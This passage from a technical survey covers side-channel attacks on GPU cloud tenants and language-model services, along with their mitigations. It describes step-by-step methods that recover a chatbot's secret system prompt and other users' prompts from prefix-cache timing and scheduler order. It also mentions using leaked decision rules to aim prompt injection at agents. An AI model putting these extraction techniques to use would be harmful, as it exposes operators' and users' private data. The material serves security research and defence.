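The attack was also conspicuous. In a separate comparison, Fu and colleagues varied the pause between the attacker's measurements:

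| Pause between measurements | Accuracy | Victim's median response time |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 2.5 seconds |
| 5 milliseconds | 62.50% | 3.8 seconds |
| 1 millisecond | 93.75% | 7.5 seconds |
| None | 95.83% | 11.8 seconds |

An operator would probably notice that responses took three times as long, but might not know why. Fu and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use the result to pick agents that act without asking, then hide malicious instructions in a document those agents will read. They did not test whether knowing the rule makes such an attack more successful.

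One tested defence takes the rule out of the model's prompt. The model always proposes the action, and a separate program decides whether to carry it out or ask the user. The classifier's accuracy fell from 95.83 to 37.50 percent, counting missing answers as errors, and the agent still made the prescribed decision in every case. But the program received reliable labels for the type of action and the user's authorisation. In a real agent, it would have to work these out, which is difficult when the agent can use many tools.

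Serving software can also combine the experts into a fixed set of kernels. Fu and colleagues found that vLLM, a widely used serving program, launched the same 216 kernels in each of 360 decode steps. This is promising, but their attack measured prefill, not decode, and they did not test it against vLLM. They also simulated the experts' activity on a programmable chip and measured the chip's power use. Keeping the activity constant brought the classifier's accuracy close to chance but more than doubled the number of active clock cycles.

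### Changing the schedule or ending the sharing

Kim and colleagues propose giving every program time slices of equal length, and suggest doing this by assigning each program the same number of GPU shares in NVIDIA's Kubernetes software. This would hide how long each program runs only if the scheduler left the GPU idle when a program finished before its slice ended. The scheduler that *Berth* measured instead moves on whenever a program runs out of work. With the idle time added, a program with 0.5 milliseconds of work in a 2-millisecond slice would waste three quarters of the slice. Kim and colleagues did not measure how much protection equal slices would give or how much GPU time they would waste.

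Another option is to change the upper limit while programs are running, so that a loop designed for one limit no longer fits. NVIDIA's software for vehicle computers already offers three limits for programs of different priority. An attacker could measure the new limit and adjust the loop, so the limit would have to change often enough to make this impractical. Shorter slices also mean more switches. At 0.2 milliseconds per switch, a GPU spends about 9 percent of its time switching with 2-millisecond slices and about 17 percent with 1-millisecond slices.

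Operators could also restrict the timing function or make it less precise. It measures in steps of half a microsecond, while the slices differ by tenths of a millisecond, so a slightly coarser timer would achieve little. Either change could also hamper developers, who use the function to find slow parts of their programs. Kim and colleagues warn that attackers may find other ways to measure time.

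Adding random delays has a similar drawback. Motta points out that small delays would leave the signal usable, while large ones would slow everyone's work. He also proposes randomising the order of operations inside the hardware, which might be harder for an attacker to average out, but he tested neither idea. *Accurate Distributed Tracing for Large-Scale AI Infrastructure* (2026) likewise leaves random scheduling and less precise timestamps to future work.

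Detecting the attack would be less disruptive than slowing every program down. Standard detectors look for unusual numbers of cache misses or other hardware events, but the attack's empty loop causes few of them. An operator could instead look for a program that keeps launching identical, nearly idle kernels, though Kim and colleagues present no tested detector of this kind.

NVIDIA acknowledged their findings and replied that such leaks are difficult to eliminate without significantly reducing performance. For very sensitive work, the company recommends keeping untrusted programs off the same GPU or separating them with MIG or confidential computing. MIG helps only if each tenant has its own instance, since Fu and colleagues succeeded inside a shared instance but picked up no timing signal from a neighbouring one. The desktop cards that Kim and colleagues tested do not offer MIG, so their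 owners would have to give each tenant a separate card, part of which would often sit idle.

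## Leaks between virtual machines and hardware partitions on one GPU

NVIDIA recommends MIG for separating untrusted programs, but both MIG and virtualized GPUs leave parts of the chip shared. Tenants can affect each other through the translation lookaside buffer (TLB), a cache for memory addresses, and on some GPUs through instructions that keep memory operations in order.

### A cache for address translations

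A GPU's page table maps a program's virtual addresses to physical locations in blocks called *pages*, which are usually 64 kilobytes or 2 megabytes. Suppose the pages are 2 megabytes and a program reads virtual address 5,000,000. This address is in page 2 (counting from 0), 805,696 bytes from the start of that page. If the page table maps page 2 to physical page 710, the hardware reads the byte at the same distance from the start of page 710.

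Looking up a page takes several slow memory reads, because NVIDIA's page tables have five levels. The GPU therefore keeps recent translations in TLBs. NVIDIA does not publish their design, so Zhang, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *TunneLs for Bootlegging*, worked it out by making the TLB and the page table disagree:

1. They read an address, which put its translation into the TLB.
2. They changed the page table so that the same address pointed to a different location.
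3. They read a chosen group of other addresses.
4. They read the first address again. If they got the data from the old location, the translation was still in the TLB. If they got the data from the new one, the other addresses had displaced it.

An ordinary tenant can't change page tables like this, but an attacker needs only the published results. On NVIDIA's GPUs, each pair of multiprocessors has its own L1 TLBs, each larger cluster has an L2 TLB, and the whole chip has one L3 TLB. An entry in the L2 or L3 TLB covers 16 neighbouring pages, or 32 megabytes with 2-megabyte pages.

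A TLB attack therefore reveals only roughly which regions of memory a victim used. One TLB entry covers about as much memory as the fully connected layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs described earlier.

A GPU can divide global memory between tenants without dividing the TLB, because each program's page table lists only the memory it may use and the TLB just speeds up the lookup. Sharing the TLB also lets a busy tenant use entries that an idle one doesn't need. But the tenants then displace each other's entries, which makes Prime+Probe possible.

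### What MIG left undivided

Zhang and colleagues found that all MIG instances on an Ampere GPU shared the L3 TLB, although NVIDIA had promised in its documents that each instance had a separate path through the entire memory system. Ampere, which includes the A100 and A30, was the first generation with MIG.

Researchers built a covert channel between two MIG instances and tested it on Puzl Cloud, a commercial service that rents out such instances. The channel carried up to 31 kilobits per second with about 99.8 percent accuracy. It still carried more than 25 kilobits per second while the tenants were training neural networks.

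To use this channel, an attacker would first have to get a malicious program into the victim's instance, perhaps by hiding it in a software library. The program could send out a 256-bit encryption key in less than a hundredth of a second, but would need 48 days to send the 16 gigabytes of weights in the L4 example.

Zhang and colleagues also made a preliminary attempt to spy on an unwilling victim. They identified which of a fixed set of six machine-learning frameworks was running in another instance, with 100 percent accuracy. *Behind Bars*, a 2026 USENIX Security Symposium paper by Gu, Levine and colleagues, instead describes the six targets as image-recognition models, and adds that the attack works only while the victim is loading its model. This limit probably exists because each instance has its own L1 and L2 TLBs, which cover so much memory that a running program rarely needs the L3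 TLB.

The shared TLB also makes speed under MIG less predictable than it is meant to be. *Improving Multi-Instance GPU Efficiency via Sub-Entry Sharing TLB Design* (2024) found that competition for the TLB slows programs in different instances.

Zhang and colleagues reported the flaw in October 2022. NVIDIA opened an internal ticket but had not updated them by the time their paper went to press in 2023. They built a countermeasure that they say effectively blocks the covert channel. According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA has since said that it mitigated the TLB side channel in Hopper, the generation after Ampere.

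### Prime+Probe between virtual machines

Jin, Guo and Zhang showed in *Exploiting TLBs in Virtualized GPUs for Cross-VM Side-Channel Attacks* (NDSS security symposium, February 2026) that one virtual machine can spy on another through the L3 TLB. The virtual machines took turns using the whole GPU, and each had a fixed portion of the GPU's memory. The attacker controlled only its own virtual machine.

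The two machines never run at the same moment, so the attacker can't measure competition directly and needs a part of the chip that still holds traces of the victim's turn when the attacker's turn comes. The data caches are poorly suited to this because a victim can overwrite most of their contents within one slice. A TLB covers far more memory, so it fills up more slowly. Under NVIDIA's virtualization software, programs also get the same virtual addresses every time they run, even when the operating system is set to randomise them. This helps the attacker because a victim's pattern repeats.

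Jin and colleagues had to solve four further problems:

- **Too little memory to fill the TLB.** CUDA normally uses 2-megabyte pages, with which an attacker would need 64 gigabytes to fill any chosen set of the L3 TLB on an NVIDIA A10. The card has only 24, and a virtual machine typically gets 4 to 12. Memory obtained through a graphics interface comes in 64-kilobyte pages, which reduces the requirement to 2 gigabytes.
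- **Other TLB levels in the way.** The L1 and L2 TLBs can answer a request before it reaches the L3 TLB. The attack empties them first, then fills and checks each L3 set from different parts of the chip.
- **Victims that use every set.** A game touches nearly all 256 sets in one slice, so knowing only whether it used a set reveals little. Jin and colleagues instead counted how many of a set's eight entries the victim had displaced, since each one adds a similar delay.
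- **Noise from the data cache.** A read takes longer when its data or page table entry is missing from the L2 cache. Jin and colleagues emptied this cache before each measurement, which reduced the standard deviation of the timings in one test from 2,845 to 157 clock cycles.

A full round of measurement took about 0.1 milliseconds, easily short enough for a time slice, which typically lasted about 2 milliseconds.

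Jin and colleagues ran both case studies on their own server, which had an A10 set up like the shared machines Microsoft rents on Azure. Each virtual machine got 8 gigabytes, a third of the card's memory. They also recorded sample traces on Azure and Alibaba Cloud, and argue from these that real clouds would have little background noise. They do not report success rates with a third tenant working on the same GPU.

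### Hidden players and visited websites

The first case study was cheating in *Counter-Strike 2*, a shooting game in which players often hide behind obstacles to ambush opponents. The attacker played in the same match and ran a virtual machine on the GPU that rendered the victim's game. The TLB pattern clearly showed whether the victim's character was moving or standing still, because the GPU has much less to redraw when the player is motionless.

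Finding the hiding place was harder because the game does not draw the attacker's character on the victim's screen when it walks past behind a wall, and the TLB patterns looked almost the same with and without it. But the game probably still does a small calculation to check whether the character is visible. Jin and colleagues detected this by counting, over 5 seconds, how often the victim displaced a certain number of entries in selected sets. They took one measurement near a suspected hiding place and another with the attacker's character behind the obstacle, within the victim's direction of view. A large difference meant the victim was hiding there.

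The test covered six possible hiding places on each of four game maps, with the victim at one place per map. The difference at the correct place was at least five times as large as at any other place on the same map. The result is clear, but the test was small, with only four correct places to find. The attacker also had to profile each map in advance to learn which TLB sets to watch.

In the second study, the victim visited websites with Microsoft's Edge browser on a virtual desktop. Jin and colleagues trained a classifier on recordings of 100 sites from one virtual machine and tested it on 20 visits to each site from another. It named the right site in 91 percent of visits, compared with 1 percent for random guessing. It recognised 44 sites every time and two others only 45 percent of the time. It sometimes confused sites from the same company, such as outlook.com and live.com. The paper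 gives 100 training recordings per site but a total of 5,000, which would be 50 per site.

This was again closed-set identification. Kim and colleagues had achieved a similar rate with 200 sites, but their attacker ran a program on the victim's own machine, while Jin and colleagues' attacker needed only a neighbouring virtual machine.

### What the TLB could reveal about a model

Neither case study's victim was running a model, so neither study extracted one. The attack could probably identify a known neural network, because a network reads its weights in the same order on every pass, and the fixed virtual addresses would let an attacker record that pattern beforehand in its own virtual machine.

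A model's pattern would be less detailed than a game's or a website's. Graphics programs use 64-kilobyte pages by default, so each TLB entry covers 1 megabyte of their memory, compared with 32 megabytes for a typical CUDA program. A model with 4 gigabytes of weights would fill only about 128 entries. As in Leaky DNN, the attacker also gets only one reading per time slice.

Even a perfect recording would not reveal the weights of an ordinary network, because their values don't affect which addresses the GPU reads.

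Prompts are different because a language model begins by looking up a row of numbers for each token, so the text affects which memory the GPU reads. But if each row has 4,096 values of 2 bytes, one TLB entry covers the rows of 4,096 tokens. The attacker could at best narrow a token down to a large group, and a prompt with many tokens would mix these groups together. Mixture-of-experts models may leak more, because the text also determines which experts' weights the GPU reads. Jin and colleagues did not test whether prompts leak in either way.

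### Memory barriers that cross MIG partitions

Gu and colleagues attacked language models across MIG instances on an H100, a Hopper GPU. They first found that MIG largely divides the L2 cache between instances. Ordinary reads and writes in one instance never displaced another instance's data, so Prime+Probe on that cache fails. The cache emptied across all instances only when a CUDA program's context on the GPU ended, which happens too rarely to help an attacker much.

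The leak comes from *memory barriers*, instructions that make a thread finish its earlier memory operations before it starts later ones. A barrier in one instance also affects the L2 cache in the others. On the H100, starting a kernel triggers barriers automatically. The attacker repeatedly times a special type of read, which takes on average 0.7 percent longer when the victim is starting kernels in quick succession. The difference is stable enough for the attacker to tell when the victim starts them. One request to GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small open language model, involved about 19,000 kernel starts.

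As a covert channel, this carried at most 1.57 kilobits per second, far less than the TLB channel on the older cards. But it worked well against victims that did not cooperate. Gu and colleagues recorded 300 runs of each of 20 public language models, varying the prompts. Their classifier identified the model with an average F1 score of 94.28 percent.

They also measured how long GPT-Neo's decode phase lasted, since every extra token makes it longer. For replies of 30 to 100 tokens, they got the exact length right 97.4 percent of the time. The lengths of the prompt and reply together can hint at the task. A summary, for example, usually has a long prompt and a short reply. Prompt length was very hard to measure for Llama 3.2 1B, whose prefill is extremely short. The attack does not recover the words or the model's weights.

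The victim processed one request at a time. If it had batched several requests, an attacker might still have seen replies end but couldn't have reliably matched them to prompts. Gu and colleagues argue that customers with small MIG instances often process requests one at a time. The researchers tested background noise only on the covert channel, whose capacity fell to 0.77 kilobits per second when two other programs each launched 3,000 kernels per second.

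The two leaks affect different generations of NVIDIA GPUs:

| GPU | L3 TLB shared between MIG instances | Neighbour's kernel starts detectable through barriers |
|---|---|---|
| A100, A30 (Ampere) | Yes | No |
| H100, H200 (Hopper) | Mitigated, according to NVIDIA | Yes |
| Blackwell | Not tested in these studies | Weaker signal, according to NVIDIA |

The A100 and A30 still allow the barrier-based covert channel, but starting a kernel on them doesn't trigger a barrier. Fu and colleagues could not detect a signal from a neighbouring instance on an A100, but this is therefore weak evidence that an H100 is safe.

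### Dividing, flushing or disguising the TLB

The most thorough remedy for TLB attacks is to give each tenant a fixed part of the TLB. A chip could also load translations at random, so that the attacker can't tell which ones the victim used. Jin and colleagues recommend either design, but both require new hardware. When they reported their attack, NVIDIA decided it was not a bug but said newer GPU generations would isolate the TLB better.

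On existing GPUs, NVIDIA's virtualization software could *flush* the TLB, or delete all its entries, at the end of every time slice. Jin and colleagues expect this to stop the attack completely. They warn that it may be too slow in practice, because every program would have to look up its translations again in each slice, but they did not measure the slowdown. The delay might be tolerable, because a full round of measurement in their attack, which includes filling all 2,048 entries of the L3 TLB, takes about 5 percent of a typical slice. Programs that use memory less predictably could lose more time.

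By default, virtual machines compete for time on the GPU, and the length of their slices varies with their workload. Jin and colleagues observed this variation on two cloud providers, Azure and Vultr. A tenant there might therefore be able to identify a neighbour's network from the length of its slices, as Kim and colleagues did between programs on one machine, though nobody tested this in the virtual machines. NVIDIA's software also offers two settings with nearly constant slices, which should hide that signal. These settings would not prevent leaks through the TLB, because the victim's translations would still be there when the attacker's turn came.

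Tenants can also try to protect themselves. Jin and colleagues suggest making random memory accesses during sensitive work to disguise the real access pattern. They also suggest that a tenant regularly time reads from widely spaced addresses. Frequent L3 TLB misses on these reads would be unusual and could indicate an attack, and the tenant could then pause its work or move to another machine. Jin and colleagues report no tests of either idea.

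Gu and colleagues suggest defending against the barrier attack by paying for a second MIG instance to produce random barriers, or by combining a model's many short kernels into fewer long ones. Combining kernels takes a lot of programming, especially when they come from closed-source libraries. They did not measure how well either defense works. NVIDIA did not tell them of any plans to fix Hopper, but said that Blackwell's stronger isolation makes the signal harder to separate from noise. AMD, whose MI300X accelerator can be partitioned in a similar way, planned to refer customers to its existing advice on side channels. Gu and colleagues had no AMD hardware to test the attack on.

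## Leaks between customers who hold different GPUs in one server

Tenants with separate GPUs in one server may still share the links between the GPUs, the PCIe connections to the host, and the host's memory and processor caches. Researchers have found leaks through all of these, although in several experiments the attacker had more access to the victim's GPU than a cloud customer normally would.

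### Filling another GPU's cache over NVLink

NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs, lets a program on one GPU read and write memory on another. In *Spy in the GPU-box*, Dutta, Naghibijouybari and colleagues (2022) studied this on a DGX-1, an NVIDIA server with eight Tesla P100 GPUs. They found that data read over the link is cached in the L2 cache of the GPU that owns the memory, not in the cache of the GPU that reads it.

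An attacker can use Prime+Probe from a different GPU than the victim's. The attacker runs a program on GPU B but reserves memory on GPU A, where the victim is working. The program reads that memory over the link between the GPUs to fill and then check GPU A's cache. In one test, a read took about 630 clock cycles if the data were still in the cache and about 950 if they were not.

The main victims were six NVIDIA sample programs, including matrix multiplication and an option-pricing formula. None of them was a neural network. A classifier identified the correct program in 99.91 percent of 7,200 test recordings, compared with about 17 percent for random guessing.

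The only test on a model used a small network that was learning to recognise handwritten digits. Its single hidden layer had 64, 128, 256 or 512 neurons. The attacker's average count of cache misses rose with each increase in size, from 5,653 for the smallest layer to 10,197 for the largest. Dutta and colleagues could also see that the network had gone through its training data twice. They describe the test as preliminary and give no success rate for single runs. The server was otherwise idle, and another program on the victim's GPU would have caused extra misses that could make a layer look larger than it was.

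They also built a covert channel and report a rate of 3.95 megabytes per second with 1.3 percent errors. They probably meant megabits. The channel used four cache sets at once, and the P100 runs at no more than about 1.5 billion cycles per second. At 3.95 megabytes per second, each set would have fewer than 200 cycles per bit, but a single timed read took at least 630 cycles.

The attacker must be able to reserve memory on the victim's GPU. That is realistic on a university or company server where every user can see all eight GPUs. A cloud provider can give each customer's virtual machine access only to the GPUs that customer rents, which should stop the attack. Customers lose little from this restriction, since they have no legitimate use for each other's GPU memory.

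### Watching traffic on the links

Attackers can also measure the traffic between GPUs, as *Beyond the Bridge* did in a short paper on NVLink congestion (2024). Zhang, Marquez and colleagues (2025), in *NVBleed*, studied this leak in more detail on a DGX-1 and on a Google Cloud machine with eight Tesla V100 GPUs. They used two kinds of measurement:

- **Timing.** The attacker repeatedly copies 256 bytes, the most that fits into one NVLink packet. Even 4 bytes of another program's traffic delayed this copy by more than 10 percent.
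- **Performance counters.** Some NVLink counters include the traffic of every program that uses a link. They show how much data moved and in which direction.

The victims were eight molecular simulations and ten neural networks in training, among them AlexNet, VGG16 and two ResNets. Guessing among the 18 would be right 5.6 percent of the time. The table gives the F1 score of the best of three classifiers:

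| GPUs the victim used | DGX-1, timing only | DGX-1, with counters | Google Cloud, timing only | Google Cloud, with counters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82.69% | 92.22% | 96.77% | 97.78% |
| 4 | 88.04% | 95.43% | 89.17% | 88.60% |
| 8 | 82.27% | 90.91% | 73.41% | 85.40% |

This was closed-set identification, and Zhang, Marquez and colleagues left recovering layer settings to future work. Two cooperating programs could also send each other data at up to 70.59 kilobits per second by creating delays on the link, with an error rate of 4.78 percent.

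Most of these results don't apply to customers with separate GPUs. If the victim uses all eight of a server's GPUs, the attacker has none to itself. The timing method also relies on the victim and attacker fetching data from each other's GPUs at the same time. Two customers who can't reach each other's GPUs would not create this kind of congestion, and the researchers accept that timing fails between virtual machines.

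The counters still leaked between virtual machines. In another test, the victim's machine had GPUs 0 and 1 and the attacker's had GPUs 2 and 3. The victim used Blender, a 3D graphics program, to draw one of 50 characters. An unused link connected GPU 1 to GPU 2. A counter on GPU 2 rose and fell with the traffic between GPUs 0 and 1, even though none of it crossed that link. A classifier identified the character from these readings with an F1 score of 88.57 percent, compared with 2 percent for guessing.

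For this test, the researchers rented one four-GPU machine from Google and created both virtual machines inside it themselves, so the result shows that the hardware leaks but not that Google's customers were exposed. The researchers did not try to use the leak to identify a neural network.

NVIDIA's restriction on performance counters offers little protection because a cloud customer can install an older driver in their own virtual machine. Slower readings help only partly, since the F1 score for the characters was still above 40 percent at one reading per second.

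The surest remedy is to put each customer's GPUs in a separate link domain, so that no active link connects them to another customer's GPUs. An operator could switch off the links between customers or rent out each linked group as a unit. Switching off an unused link does not affect neighbouring customers, but fixed groups waste GPUs. If the smallest group has four GPUs, a customer who needs two leaves the other two idle. Zhang, Marquez and colleagues tested neither arrangement. They also did not test the A100's links or NVSwitch, the switch chip that connects GPUs in newer servers, so it is unclear whether current machines leak in the same way.

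### Congestion on the PCIe bus

Even without NVLink, GPUs exchange data with the host over PCIe, and several devices may share a PCIe switch. If the switch can pass 24 gigabytes per second to the host, an attacker copying data at that rate will see their transfer slow down whenever a neighbour behind the same switch copies data too. A neural network moves data in a regular pattern, so these slowdowns could help identify the network.

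An earlier attack, Invisible Probe, measured this congestion between GPUs, network cards and solid-state drives. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) classify it as a cross-GPU attack in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*. They classify two related attacks, LockedDown and *Veiled Pathways*, as single-GPU attacks. LockedDown timed transfers between the host and a GPU, and *Veiled Pathways* looked for leaks in parts of the GPU outside its computing cores.

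An operator can avoid congestion at a shared switch by putting each customer's GPUs behind a different one. This limits the number of customers per server to the number of switches, and customers with small jobs may leave GPUs idle. It also doesn't separate the customers' traffic once it reaches the host's memory.

### Timing the host's memory

Song and colleagues found a leak between two GPUs that had separate PCIe connections and no NVLink. Both GPUs read and wrote host memory through the same *memory controller*, the part of the processor that handles access to the memory chips. The attacker's program repeatedly read its own buffer in host memory and timed the reads. It did not need administrator rights, performance counters or access to the victim's GPU.

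The researchers call the delay *footprint-sensitive* because it depended less on how much data the victim moved than on how many different memory pages it touched. In one test, the victim wrote a constant 4 gigabytes per second. The attacker's reads took about as long as on an idle machine when the victim kept reusing a small region of memory, but about 80 nanoseconds longer when it spread the same traffic over a large region. The effect levelled off once the region exceeded about 24 megabytes.

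The likely cause is address translation. An *input/output memory management unit* (IOMMU) translates the addresses a GPU uses for host memory and blocks those it may not access. It keeps recent translations in a small cache:

1. The victim writes to more pages than this cache covers.
2. The IOMMU has to look up the missing translations in tables in host memory.
3. These lookups compete with the attacker's reads at the memory controller, so the reads take longer.

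Each GPU had its own IOMMU and translation cache, so the attacker's signal did not come from entries displaced from a shared cache. The signal disappeared when the researchers switched off address translation and returned when they switched it back on. This is good evidence that translation contributes to the signal, although switching it off may also have changed other parts of the data path.

Only writes from the GPU to the host produced a strong signal. The attack therefore worked best on models too large for the GPU's memory, because their operators keep some of the weights in host memory and constantly move data between the two. On a server with two processors, the attacker estimated the length of each reply from how long the delays lasted. When the researchers fixed the lengths in advance, the estimates had a rank correlation of up to 0.998 with the true lengths, where 1 means a perfect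 ordering. When they let the model end its replies naturally, the correlation fell to between 0.71 and 0.80.

These figures count only cases in which the attacker could tell where one request ended and the next began. The attacker could do this for six of nine newly started victim processes in the main test. It was not possible when requests were a second or less apart, or when the model answered two requests at once. The memory also had to be under load already, or the attacker had to create that load. The timing method generally sorted replies into short, medium and long no better than a simple measure of how busy the victim was.

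The attacker could sometimes infer that a model had refused a request, because refusals tend to be short. For one version of the open model Qwen2.5, this method had a balanced accuracy of 95.5 percent on 44 prompts. For a larger version, it reached 65 and 82 percent in two runs and failed in a third. It did not work for Mistral-7B, which refused only 2 of 22 prompts that should have triggered a refusal.

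Services that use a GPU more efficiently may be harder to attack. The researchers tested the serving program vLLM with LMCache, which moves parts of the KV cache to host memory. The attacker did no better than chance in any of four configurations, probably because the software wrote in short bursts. On that rented machine, simulated traffic leaked only when it averaged more than about 2 gigabytes per second. But on another machine, a small model leaked at less than 1 gigabyte per second, so staying below 2 gigabytes per second would not protect every server.

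As a covert channel, the method carried 20 bits per second with almost no errors. At that rate, a malicious program could send a 256-bit key in 13 seconds, but sending the 16 gigabytes of weights in the L4 example would take about 200 years.

The most effective remedy tested was to place the tenants on different memory controllers. A victim delayed the attacker's reads by 336 nanoseconds when they shared a controller, but by only 0.3 nanoseconds when they did not. Separating tenants this way requires a server with more than one controller and limits where the operator can place jobs. Switching off the IOMMU's translation also removes the signal, but it removes a barrier that keeps one customer's GPU out of another's memory.

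Victims can also protect themselves by always accessing the same amount of host memory. When the victim always accessed 256 megabytes, the attacker's accuracy in telling two workloads apart fell from 96 to 47 percent, about the same as guessing. This uses extra memory bandwidth, and Song and colleagues did not measure how much it would slow a real service. Differences in the victim's data rate could still leak.

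### Tokens in the processor's cache

Host memory can reveal the words a language model processes if it holds the model's *embedding table*, which has a row of numbers for each token. In *Spill The Beans*, Adiletta and Sunar (2025) watched the CPU's cache to detect which rows a model had fetched. The attacker needs no access to the GPU, even if the GPU does nearly all of the model's computation.

The method is called *Flush+Reload*, and it requires the attacker and victim to use the same physical copy of the table:

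1. The attacker opens the same model file as the victim, and the operating system keeps one copy in memory for both.
2. The attacker removes parts of selected rows from the cache with a processor instruction that any program can use.
3. The victim's model processes or generates a token and fetches its row.
4. The attacker reads the selected rows again and times each read. A fast read means that the victim has just used that token.

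This is much more precise than the TLB attacks, in which one entry could cover thousands of tokens. A processor typically caches memory in 64-byte pieces, and a row of 4,096 two-byte values takes up 8,192 bytes. Each piece inside a row therefore belongs to a single token.

Only the embedding lookup has to use processor memory. Gao, Hu and colleagues explain in *I Know What You Said* that popular programs for running models locally do this lookup on the processor by default and can leave the other layers to the GPU. Adiletta and Sunar suspect that NVIDIA's *unified memory*, which lets the processor and GPU use the same addresses, kept the embedding rows in processor memory during their tests.

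From a single run, Adiletta and Sunar recovered 80 to 90 percent of an API key, a secret code that gives a program access to an online service. For English text, they recovered up to 40 percent of the tokens. The rate is lower because English uses a much larger vocabulary than an API key does, so the attacker has to check more rows, and more traces disappear from the cache before the attacker reads them.

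Gao and colleagues recovered more text by using language models to correct the recordings. Reply tokens appear at regular intervals, while false readings appear at random, so a model trained on this difference can remove errors and fill gaps. Prompts are harder to recover because the victim processes their tokens together, which loses their order. The attacker uses the recovered reply to help put the prompt tokens back in order.

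In tests with llama.cpp, the recovered replies differed from the originals by 5.2 percent on average and the recovered prompts by 17.3 percent, measured by how much text would have to be inserted, deleted or replaced. Text this accurate is enough to understand most conversations, but a model that fills gaps with likely words could get a name or number wrong without making the sentence look odd.

In a cloud, the attacker's main obstacle is the need to share a copy of the model with the victim. Customers in separate virtual machines normally have separate copies, but some hosts save memory by merging identical pages. If both customers load the same public model, such a host may merge their embedding tables. If the model is private, an attacker without its file can't create a matching copy for the host to merge.

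Operators can turn off page merging and stop other users from reading the model file. Each virtual machine then needs its own copy of the file in memory. Moving the embedding table to the GPU would also keep these lookups out of the processor's cache. The 32,001-word table in the LeftoverLocals demonstration would take about 262 megabytes of GPU memory at 2 bytes per value.

Moving the table may not help on chips whose processor and GPU share a cache. *SLAC* (2026) describes an attack on Apple's chips in which a program running entirely on the processor monitors the GPU's use of the shared cache. The attack uses a form of Prime+Probe, so it doesn't need a shared copy of the victim's data. The result doesn't carry over directly to servers with separate GPU cards, because they are built differently.

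### Renting the whole server

A provider can remove all of these paths between customers by renting the whole server to one of them. A customer who needs only one GPU in an eight-GPU server would then have to pay for all eight, and the other seven would sit unused unless the customer found work for them. Customers whose jobs are large enough to fill the server lose little.

A customer with a server to itself still has to protect its users from each other. If a company runs a language model on a server where employees can start their own programs, one employee could use the processor's cache to read another's conversations. To prevent this, the company would have to keep other programs off the server or protect the model file and its embedding table as a provider would.

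## Recovering prompts from cache timing in language-model services

Most attacks in the preceding sections require the attacker to run a program on the victim's machine. An attacker who can only send text to a language-model service may still learn about its other users. If the serving software shares its cache between users, the speed of a reply can reveal that someone else recently sent the same text.

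Prefix caching works because a token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it. If two prompts share their first 1,000 tokens, the keys and values for those tokens are the same, so the software can load them for the second prompt instead of recomputing them.

Loading a cached token is much faster than processing a new one. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (Song, Pang and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a model with 7 billion weights on an NVIDIA A100 takes about 0.045 milliseconds to process a new token and about 0.00035 milliseconds to load a cached one. For 1,000 tokens, the times are about 45 milliseconds and 0.35 milliseconds. Someone who sends a text for the first time and gets an unusually quick reply can therefore infer that another user sent the same opening. The quick reply doesn't identify that user, and the sender must already have the text or guess it.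 The sender must also act soon, because cache entries at OpenAI and Anthropic expired after about five minutes without use, according to the documentation that Song, Pang and colleagues consulted.

### Guessing a prompt piece by piece

Suppose the unknown part of a prompt has eight tokens, and each is one of four possible words. An attacker who could test only complete prompts might have to try all 4⁸ = 65,536 combinations. If the cache matches prompts token by token, the attacker can test the four options for the first token, keep the one that gets a quicker reply, and move on to the second. That takes at most 8 × 4 = 32 guesses.

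Serving software can make this harder by matching text in blocks of several tokens. A guess then gets a quicker reply only if the whole block is right:

| Tokens per block | Combinations per block | Number of blocks | Most guesses needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 8 | 32 |
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 64 |
| 4 | 256 | 2 | 512 |
| 8 | 65,536 | 1 | 65,536 |

The attacker needs at most (*n* / *b*) × *c*^*b* guesses to recover *n* unknown tokens in blocks of *b* tokens, with *c* options per token. Real vocabularies contain tens of thousands of tokens, but the attacker can use a second language model to predict the likely ones. Even with ten plausible options per token, a block of 16 tokens has 10^16 combinations.

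Blocks give much less protection when the prompt is a filled-in form. If everything in a block is known except a first name, an attacker with a list of 1,000 names needs at most 1,000 guesses, however large the block is. According to Song, Pang and colleagues, InputSnatch, another attack from 2024, could recover blocks of 16 tokens from the serving program vLLM only if the attacker knew the fixed structure of the prompt.

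### System prompts from response times

Song, Pang and colleagues attacked SGLang, a serving program that matched prompts token by token. It ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 70B on a server with two A100s. The victim was a chatbot with a secret system prompt, and the attacker could also send text directly to the server over a local network. The attack had four steps:

1. The attacker asks the chatbot an ordinary question. The chatbot puts its system prompt in front of the question, so the server caches the system prompt.
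2. The attacker sends the server the part of the system prompt recovered so far, plus a guess at the next token, and requests a reply of one token.
3. The attacker compares the response time with that of the same text followed by a very unlikely token. If the guess is faster, it is probably right.
4. The attacker sends about 15 unrelated requests, which push the older entries out of the cache. The attacker's own guesses then can't cause false matches later.

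With one timing per guess, the attacker recognised 88 percent of correct tokens but also accepted 10 percent of wrong ones. With ten timings per guess, these rates improved to 99 and 0.3 percent. The attacker can repeat the measurement because the chatbot sends its system prompt again with every question. Repeated measurement would not work for a private message sent only once, because clearing the cache would remove that message too.

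A language model trained on similar system prompts suggested the next tokens. Song, Pang and colleagues report a recovery accuracy of 89.0 percent, with an average of 5.57 guesses and 111.46 requests per recovered token. This is about 20 requests per guess. That matches ten timings of the guess and ten of the unlikely token, so the count apparently leaves out the requests that fill and clear the cache.

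The 100 most successful of the 200 attempts recovered an average of only 11.58 tokens of the system prompt, less than a typical sentence, so the 89 percent is not the share of each prompt that the attack recovered. The best attempt recovered 81 tokens with 10,260 requests, and the recovered text, as published, breaks off in mid-sentence. The attacker gave up on a token after 80 wrong guesses. Song, Pang and colleagues attribute the short recoveries to the model that suggested tokens, not to the timing, and expect a better model to recover more.

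### Prompts from the order of replies

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What You Asked*, used the order in which the server answered requests. When requests had to wait, SGLang's scheduler first served those that shared the longest opening with text in the cache. Suppose the victim's prompt begins "My doctor prescribed", each word is one token, and the attacker has already recovered "My doctor":

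1. The attacker sends many identical dummy requests that consist of "My doctor" and a very unlikely word. They keep the GPU busy, so later requests have to wait, and they also enter the cache.
2. The attacker sends the candidates "My doctor said", "My doctor thinks" and "My doctor prescribed".
3. The attacker sends a second group of the same dummy requests.
4. The scheduler sorts the waiting requests. The dummies and the correct candidate match three cached words, while the wrong candidates match only two. The server therefore answers the correct candidate before the second group of dummies and the wrong candidates after it.

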